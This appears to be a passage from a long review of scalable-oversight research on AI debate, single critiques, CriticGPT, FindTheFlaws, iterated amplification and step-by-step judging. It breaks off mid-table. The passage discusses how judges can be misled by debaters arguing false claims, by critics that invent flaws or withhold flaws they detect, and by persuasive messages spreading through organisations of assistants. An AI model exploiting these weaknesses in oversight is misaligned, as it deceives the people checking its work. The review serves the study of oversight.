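The debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other four groups started between 50% and 52%. Some of the debate group's improvement may therefore be regression to the mean, because unusually low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

If everyone in the group had ignored the debate and guessed again, they would have averaged 50%, a gain of 8.7 points. This is about half of the observed 16.3-point gain, and roughly the most that regression to the mean could explain.

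The true share is probably smaller, because only 23 of the 92 people changed their first answer. If those changes had nothing to do with the truth, they should have been equally common among the 54 people who started wrong and the 38 who started right. That would give 13.5 corrections and 9.5 losses, a net gain of 4 people. The actual net gain was 15, which would be unlikely if the changes were random (p ≈ 0.01). So regression to the mean might account for a quarter to a half of the improvement.

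The study contains a better estimate of the effect. People in the two discussion groups also read a debate alone and answered again before they talked to anyone. Together with the simple debate group, they make 324 people:

| | Simple debate group | All three groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 324 |
| Right before the debate | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Right after the debate | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Switched to the right answer | 19 | 58 |
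| Switched to the wrong answer | 4 | 25 |

Accuracy in the larger sample starts close to chance, so regression to the mean hardly matters. It rises by 10 points instead of 16, and the gain is very unlikely to be a fluke (p < 0.001). The final accuracy is also clearly better than chance, unlike 53 right answers out of 92. But people still chose the false statement about two times in five after reading a debate.

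Whether debate is better than consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate group and 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy group, a difference of about 9 points that isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25). The true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Including all 324 people who read a debate gives a difference of 10 points, which still isn't significant (p ≈ 0.11) because the consultancy group has only 80 people. Detecting a 9-point difference reliably would have required about 500 people in each group.

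One could instead compare how much people improved. They gained 16.3 points with debate and lost 2.5 with consultancy. That difference passes the usual significance threshold (p ≈ 0.03), but only because it counts the debate group's recovery from a low start as an effect of debate. With the larger sample, the difference in gains isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.10). Debate seems to have helped these people, though there was no comparison group that simply answered twice. The evidence that it helped more than consultancy is suggestive but weak.

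### Beliefs, related questions and confidence

In the simple debate group, people who began with a false view of the general topic improved from 20% to 44% on the specific question, and people who began with a true one improved from 62% to 70%. Neither change is significant by itself. It's encouraging that the first group moved towards the truth, but most of them still chose the false statement, and they had more room to improve than the second group.

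One group answered a different question from the one debated, to test whether a correction carries over to other questions. For example, a person might read the debate about American policy and then say whether the Concorde accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group's accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as that of people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But with 89 people, 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. If the benefit does carry over, a single fact may explain it, since anyone who has just learned that the Concorde carried passengers for years can guess what kind of flight crashed.

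High confidence was a rather poor guide to accuracy. Among people who read a debate about a question before answering it, those who reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Those who reported at least 85, only 28% of the sample, were right 75% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' story debates, by contrast, verdicts with confidence of at least 75% were right 94% of the time.

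### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge better than one. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident people more weight changed these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

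Much of this follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

For p = 0.59, roughly the accuracy of one person after a debate, a majority of three would be right 63% of the time, which is close to what Carro and colleagues found. If p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. Three people who are each right 45% of the time have a right majority only 43% of the time. The improvement of 19 points therefore combines the effects of debate and voting, since voting can lower accuracy before the debate and raise it afterwards.

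Members of a group don't judge independently if they share a misconception. In half of the 72 groups, most members started with a true view of the general topic, and the share of correct group votes rose from 67% before the debate to 83% after it. In the other half, most members started with a false view, and the share rose from 19% to 42%, so these groups were still wrong more often than right.

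Like consultancy, discussion seems to have made people more confident but no more accurate. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each participant talked to two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without being told they were AI. Accuracy rose by an insignificant three points and confidence by five.

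### The same questions with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge debates on these questions. The models had an advantage because they could answer many of the questions correctly without a debate.

| Judge (an AI model) | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
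| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (p < 0.01) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small model, fell to the level of guessing. To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false view of the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with false views had moved towards the truth. The comparison is imperfect because a model told to play a sceptic may stay in the role after it has seen that the other side is right. Carro and colleagues also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason to, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have been confusing.

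Panels of seven AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, were no more accurate than panels of three, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only when a panel had seven judges who were drawn from different models and played different people. It raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

Rahman and colleagues got a better result from AI judges on the COVID-19 claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when it role-played one of the human participants and the debaters knew which one. Without a role, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the people.

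Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to revise a belief. This fits their results, since most participants presumably knew nothing about American aviation policy, while the larger AI models knew something about it. It also fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that AI judges gained most from debate when the article was hidden from them.

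### Facts the judge could have looked up

If this explanation is right, the two human studies are more like the story experiments than they appear, because the debaters still had facts that the judges didn't. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI speakers web pages to cite, some reliable and some containing misinformation, and the judges couldn't read them. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use the internet or any other source. With a search engine, many of them could probably have found out about the supersonic ban within a minute.

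| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | COVID-19, with strong opinions | Ten technologies, with weak opinions |
| Judges in debates | 51 selected people, about nine sessions each | 92 people in the simple debate, one session each |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with web sources | Claude Opus 4.5, without supplied sources |
| Judge's role | Asks questions | Reads the transcript |
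| Final lead over consultancy | 10 points | 9 points, not significant |

The COVID-19 debates also relied mainly on evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label how the speakers tried to persuade the judges. The models found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, and logical inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7 or 8%. The judges were mostly choosing between two sets of facts. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether debate helps people follow a chain of reasoning.

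Both studies also lack a comparison with an ordinary AI assistant that gives its own best answer. Participants in *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, checked claims alone, with a web search, with an AI model, or with both. At every level of education, they were more accurate with the model than alone or with a web search. They were most accurate with both. The claims and participants differed from those in the debate studies, so the results can't be compared directly. But an assistant that is usually right may help people at least as much as two debaters, one of which always argues for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people talk to one AI model and only some of them see arguments. The researchers tentatively predicted that the arguments would make people more accurate.

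Neither debate study used claims that take many steps to check, such as a proof or a computer program. Carro and colleagues say that their questions are hard only because people don't know the subject. They also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists verify them. A careful judge might dispute one general statement that they count as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

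The researchers also supplied the false claims themselves, rather than using mistakes made by AI models. They told a model to defend the false claims and a copy of the same model to defend the truth. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the copy may well make it too. If both copies overlook a wrong sign in a proof, the debate that the mathematician reads won't mention it.

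## Is one critique enough, or does the judge need the full exchange?

A debate lasts several rounds, and most experiments can't show which rounds helped the judge. In the critique protocol, the judge decides after reading only the answer and the critic's first message. She has less to read, and the developer pays for fewer AI messages. But nobody replies to the critic, so the judge has to notice on her own if the critic invents a flaw.

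The protocol relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it takes place in a video game. The narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who missed that clue can confirm the critique in seconds.

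### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some summaries came from an AI model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each summary, one person worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, which is more help than the single message of the basic protocol. People could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

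With this help, people found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They mostly adopted the model's critiques and edited only 15% of those. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but people also found more serious ones. People found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54% without help.

Reviewers might have accepted whatever the model wrote, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had planted in each one. They then checked whether reviewers had found that flaw and whether the other objections reviewers raised were valid.

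| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid objections per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. The share of valid objections hardly changed, but people made more objections, so the number of invalid ones rose too. Invalid objections do little harm when the summary is misleading. With a good summary, they could cause a false alarm, but the experiment didn't ask people to accept or reject anything. Even with help, more than half of the reviewers missed the planted flaw.

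The reviewers had the passage and were told to read only as much of it as they needed, so the critiques mostly helped them find where to look. A critic can also fail to mention a flaw it has detected. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. The gap didn't clearly shrink as models got larger, so even large models may detect flaws they don't describe.

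### Reviewing code with a critic

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that files in a folder whose name begins the same way would also pass. A programmer can confirm this by testing a file in "/safedir-private".

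The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When reviewers had AI assistance, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often deleted some of these but less often added their own.

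Contractors then rated the reviews side by side without knowing who had written each one. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and less because they didn't know particular software libraries or because the bugs were difficult. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

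According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques against those of ordinary ChatGPT, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes.

Invented bugs are partly a matter of how hard the critic looks. CriticGPT's developers generated 28 samples for each program and selected critiques by

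score = predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised,

where another model predicts how highly a contractor would rate the critique. A larger λ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones and more petty complaints. Reviewers can delete an invented bug if they recognise it. OpenAI concedes that they sometimes didn't, and mislabelled answers as a result.

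Both main test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so the study can't show how often an invented bug would lead a reviewer to reject a correct program. It also measured the quality of written reviews rather than the accuracy of verdicts. The programs were short, and each bug was in one place, whereas real mistakes can be spread across an answer.

The models in both studies are now old. Current critics are much better, but the answers they have to check are also harder to fault. Saunders and colleagues had already found in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that their critiques of those answers were still more helpful than smaller models' critiques.

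### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues compared a single critique with a full debate, using AI models as judges. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, it also saw the proposer's defence of the answer. In the critique version, it saw the critic's opening message instead, and in the full debate it saw that message and later speeches from both sides.

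The table gives the share of wrong verdicts. The last column shows how often the critic was wrong about whether the answer was correct.

| Debaters and judge (all AI models) | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
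| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

In the first three pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points over consultancy. The other two pairings showed no significant gain, though a gain of up to 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

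The improvement over consultancy came mostly from fewer false acceptances. As a share of all verdicts, these fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus. False alarms changed by less than 3 points. After a debate, the judges still accepted about 33% of wrong answers in the Qwen pairing, 22% with Gemini and 47% with Opus.

Part of the reduction came from undoing the harm done by consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, false acceptances made up 16.0% of its verdicts. The share was 27.7% with consultancy and 18.5% with debate. Debate improved on judging alone only by reducing false alarms, which fell from 21.0% to 0.8%. Without help, Opus 4.5 had rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself.

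Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. The judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash gave a different verdict on only one of the 120 puzzles, so a large effect on that judge is unlikely even though the sample was small.

### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that two conditions have to hold. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that isn't enough. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was wrong more often than a judge who saw only the answer, so following the critic couldn't help. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic and the judge were about equally good.

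A further test with the larger Qwen debaters supports this condition. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions reduced the lead to 7.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Macro-F1 in the debates stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the lead shrank because the judge did better without a critic.

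The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of taking it on trust. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. A point's subtree size counts the point itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the top one. The top point then has a subtree size of n, and the other n − 1 points have a size of 1 each.

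The proposer's program rejected small totals only if they were below n. It therefore failed to reject a total of 3 for three points, although the smallest possible total is 5. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples given with the problem, found no mistake and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, checked the three-point case itself and rejected the program.

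*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports both this success and a failure by the gpt-oss judge. The program was correct for every input except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this input, but the judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly showed the program handling zero separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus read the transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The table covers only correct verdicts.

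| Judge (an AI model) | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that improved | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two weaker judges seem to have relied on the critique instead of doing their own work. People, too, may well read a program less carefully once an assistant has commented on it.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the results can't separate their effects. The error rates don't show that checking mattered either, because in the three successful pairings a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the real judge, though copying would fail if the critic lied. The evidence that checking mattered comes from transcripts labeled by Claude, and no person verified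 the labels.

### What is a rebuttal for?

In theory, a rebuttal exposes invented flaws. The circuit debates don't need one, because the judge can look up the gate that Bob says is wrong and see that it's right. A claimed flaw in a real proof is harder to check. Suppose a critic says that line 40 has the wrong sign, and the mathematician sees that the sign does differ from an earlier formula. Without a reply, she would reject a correct proof. But the proposer replies that line 38 multiplies both sides by −1, so she checks that line and drops the objection.

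A rebuttal of this kind prevents false alarms, so it helps little if critics rarely invent flaws. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic objected to a correct answer in 3.5% of cases with Qwen, 0.8% with Gemini and 1.7% with Opus. Even perfect rebuttals could therefore have removed false objections to only about 34 programs and three puzzles.

The critics also had little reason to invent errors. Under the instructions for the programming tasks, a critic loses if it disagrees with an answer that the judge considers correct, and it can win by agreeing. A critic rewarded for every rejection would have more reason to invent errors, so the test provides little evidence about how well rebuttals work against a dishonest critic.

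But the rebuttals didn't help much, even when there were invented flaws to expose. With the larger Qwen models, there were about 34 such flaws, yet false alarms made up 3.4% of verdicts with or without rebuttals. In one transcript, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, so its result didn't match the expected output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. In an Opus debate, the critic misread a 6 in the answer grid as a 7 and kept to that reading after the proposer quoted the row again.

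The smaller Qwen pairing gave rebuttals the most to do, since its critic objected to a correct answer in 10.7% of cases. There, the later speeches changed many verdicts:

| Qwen3-4B as judge | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| False acceptances | 11.1% | 14.9% |
| All errors | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The later speeches reduced false alarms but increased false acceptances by almost the same amount. The judge became more willing to accept answers in general, without getting better at telling real flaws from invented ones. "Rebuttals add nothing" is therefore a misleading summary for this pairing, because the rebuttals changed which kind of error the judge made.

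The judge can also invent a flaw after the debate is over. In one programming task, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that the program worked. The judge rejected it because of a supposed bug that an earlier line already prevented. The debaters could not correct this because the judge raised the objection only in its verdict. The same problem arose in the story debates, where some people ended the debate right after changing their minds.

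A single critique looks like good value when the critic is honest and better than the judge. The researchers estimate that, with the larger Qwen models, one critique cost about 2 cents per programming problem and a full debate about 6 cents. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would help when developers train models through debate. The results also don't settle whether human judges need the full exchange. The rebuttals in the two-turn story experiment didn't help people, but the opening arguments hadn't helped them either.

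### Caught errors and lucky verdicts

Lucky verdicts count as correct in all of these error rates. Claude Opus reviewed Qwen3-4B's correct rejections and marked 30% to 75% of them, depending on the protocol, as lucky, meaning the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

The planted flaws in the summary and code studies avoid this problem because the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al., 2025) provides harder material with the flaws already labeled.

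| Material | Where the errors come from | What the labels contain |
|---|---|---|
| 95 problems from mathematics, physics, finance and other fields | An AI model inserted them and the researchers checked them | The faulty step and an explanation |
| 191 advanced science questions | An AI model drafted wrong solutions and experts revised most of them to fool non-experts | The first faulty step |
| 222 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the mistakes itself | Clinicians' comments |
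| 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | AI models argued for right and wrong answers | Experts' comments on each sentence |
| 648 programming problems | AI models inserted bugs and wrote faulty arguments about the code | Programmers' comments on the arguments |

Human experts also attempted some of these tasks, and their results show how much the two scoring methods can differ. The first column below gives the share of flawed items that the experts recognised as flawed, and the second gives the share for which they named the error recorded in the label.

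| What human experts judged | Recognised as flawed | Named the right error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 44% | 34% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

Programmers recognised nearly all the arguments that misjudged a program, but for about a third of the ones they recognised, they didn't name the error the first expert had labelled. Some of these verdicts may have been lucky. Others probably rested on a real error the first expert hadn't mentioned, or on the same error described differently. An AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds uncertainty. Naming an error is also easier to score in Lojban, where the errors are violations of grammar, than in law.

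Programmers did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason, naming the labelled flaw in only 26% of them. Experts disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so the true rate of missed flaws is probably lower than 74%. But a judge who already agrees with a conclusion has little reason to look for mistakes in the argument, and a critic could exploit this by giving a bad reason to reject a wrong answer.

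The same problem kept Elasky and colleagues from using mathematics in their main experiments. In pilot debates, models often reached the correct final number through steps that made no sense. If a critic had exposed such a step and the judge had rejected the solution, the rejection would have counted as a false alarm because the final number matched the answer key.

An answer key can also be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the AI judge appeared to accept 90% of incorrect programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. The researchers traced this to unclear tasks and faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates including the first and last day, but the test expected one date fewer, so a judge that accepted the correct program was counted as wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

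The science questions in FindTheFlaws would allow a fairer test of whether rebuttals help human judges. One group of judges would read only the critique, and another would also read the proposer's reply. Both groups would give a verdict and name any faulty step. Half of the solutions could be correct, and the critic could earn a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution.

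## Does dividing a question into smaller ones help people find errors?

A critique helps the judge only if the critic can find the flaw. Amplification is meant to work without such a critic by having assistants report on every part of the question, such as each lemma in a manuscript. But someone has to find suitable parts, and together they must contain everything that matters. Experiments with people have had trouble with both requirements.

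### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person could train an assistant to answer questions that she can't answer herself. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats these steps:

1. The person receives a question and asks the model a smaller one that would help her answer it.
2. The model replies, and she asks another. After a fixed number of these exchanges, she answers the original question.
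3. A second model learns to imitate her, both in the smaller questions she asks and in how she combines the replies.
4. This imitator takes her place and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
5. The first model learns to give the same answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first the model replies at random, so the person can answer only questions she could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, she can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which it then learns to answer too.

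In one test problem, a table shows where each of 64 items moves in one shuffle, and the question is where a given item ends up after many identical shuffles. To find its position after eight shuffles, one can ask where it is after four, and then where an item in that position will be after four more. The model therefore only needs to answer correctly for four shuffles. Each stage roughly doubles the number of shuffles it can handle, and after five stages it can handle 63.

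Mistakes also carry over, and nobody in the procedure looks for them. If the model answers questions about four shuffles correctly 99% of the time, its answers about eight shuffles are right only about 98% of the time, because each one relies on two four-shuffle answers.

The model learned five problems of this kind almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. But a simple program did the splitting instead of a person, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. Their example of such a task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. She would still have to decide how to weigh lower cost against greater reliability, and the model would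 learn this value judgement from how she combines the answers.

In debate, an opponent picks one sub-claim and the judge checks only that one. In amplification, the person or her imitator chooses the parts, and a separate copy of the model, not assigned a side, answers each one. She doesn't need an opponent who can locate the flaw, but she will miss an error in anything she doesn't ask about. She also has to rely on every answer. If a manuscript has 200 lemmas and the report on each is right 99% of the time, about two reports will be wrong, and she won't know which.

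### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a related idea with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by dividing it into sub-claims and supporting each with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

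The judges hadn't read the review, and they judged one step at a time. Some judges saw one sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

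For comparison, some people judged the main claim with nothing else, and others judged it with quotations but no sub-claims.

| What judges saw | False acceptances | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 55% |
| Main claim and quotations, in one step | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, in about four separate steps | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 69% |

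These figures make the method look safer than it was. False acceptances were rare mainly because the method rejected most claims, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought also chose the pass marks for each row after seeing the data, aiming for few false acceptances. With a more ordinary pass mark, the divided version accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, so it was right just under 60% of the time.

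Only the last two rows show the effect of dividing the argument, and they differ by about four points. Ought says the results don't show whether the difference is real. Some judges in the divided version also saw more text. Most of the improvement over the first row came from the quotations, which gave the judges information about a review they hadn't read. The experiment didn't include judges who saw all the steps together, so it can't show whether separating them helped or hurt.

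Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and this disagreement causes many false alarms when every step has to pass. If judges approve a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time. Even if they approve 99.9% of sound steps, a correct proof of 1,000 lines has only a 37% chance of passing.

Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances under the more ordinary pass mark. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The mistake was in the step from the sub-claims to the main claim. The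 second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation from the review could show what the reviewer hadn't said.

In another case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Remarks elsewhere in the review suggested that they were older, including a mention that one was a college graduate, but these were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

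True claims failed for a similar reason. In half of the 12 false alarms, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One film review described how a decent woman puts up with a racist, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, but no single sentence does. Other false alarms came from badly written claims, and mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of the 12.

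Ought suggests letting the second expert explain an objection in words and making each step simpler, which would require more steps. The first change would probably have helped with the Chinese ban. More steps might help with indirect evidence, but they would also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument.

### Rating a summary without reading the book

The film reviews were about a page long, whereas Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages.

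People trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing pairs of summaries the model wrote. They took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and one and a half minutes to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. That is over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks, so dividing the work saved a lot of time.

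But the raters could check each summary only against the text directly below it, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries. If one of these wrongly said that a character had died, a rater would have had to treat the same mistake in the next summary as accurate. Wu and colleagues think letting raters consult the book might have helped, but this would have made the system and the raters' task more complicated.

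Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the model's finished summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because they contained the errors from all the stages below.

Some errors are impossible to notice from one part alone. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model summarised this as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance. A rater who saw only the passage would have had little reason to object. Similarly, summaries of the early chapters of a mystery may leave out a clue that seems trivial until the last chapter.

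The tree of summaries lets readers trace some mistakes. Someone who doubts the marriage proposal can follow it down to the passage and read the surrounding pages. This doesn't work for omissions. If two characters slowly come to resent each other through dozens of small incidents, each incident may be too minor for a chapter summary. The theme is then lost, even though every rater approved an accurate summary of what they saw.

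In a proof, one lemma may use "smooth" to mean that a function has one derivative, while another uses it to mean infinitely many. A reviewer checking each lemma separately could correctly conclude that it follows from its assumptions, and the theorem could still be false.

### Are people bad at dividing problems?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people are generally bad at dividing intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people should know this. In one of his examples, a business owner needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. He describes this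 argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions.

Wentworth also cites an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018, in which people solved programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The teams solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. A participant told him that people spent most of their turn catching up, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem. But ten minutes is very short, and one defender of amplification, who had predicted the poor result, would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

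Other replies concern differences between people and copies of an AI model. One is that copies needn't compete for credit and promotion as employees do. Wentworth answers that he saw plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. He finds it more convincing that developers can train one model in an elaborate way of working and then copy it, whereas a company has to teach every employee how to work with the others. He thinks testing such methods on people should be a high priority.

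Christiano and colleagues also require less of amplification than Wentworth does. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the difference and the process can continue. This argument supports amplification as a way of training models, but a mathematician checking a manuscript needs dividing the question to work for that manuscript.

Her task is easier than the ones Wentworth describes in one respect. The author has already divided the proof into lemmas and lines, so she doesn't have to divide an unsolved problem. His objection is therefore weaker for checking a proof than for writing one. It still applies when an answer isn't divided into useful parts, or when the error is in how the parts fit together.

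Wentworth raises another worry that also applies to checking. In a large organisation of assistants, one might write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and others may pass the message on because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. With enough assistants, the messages that reach the top could be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate, even if every assistant is trying to help.

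### Showing people an answer in parts

AI models can now split simple factual text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 longer answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text, for example because they said "he" without naming anyone. However, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that splitting claims doesn't consistently help when AI models do the checking, and that the way a claim is split affects the verdict.

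Recent studies with people mostly test tools that break up an answer or point to the relevant facts, rather than a full check of every sub-claim. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students decided whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes per answer. All the answers showed their reasoning, and some students also saw highlights the model had added to mark the key facts in the question and where its reasoning used them.

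| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
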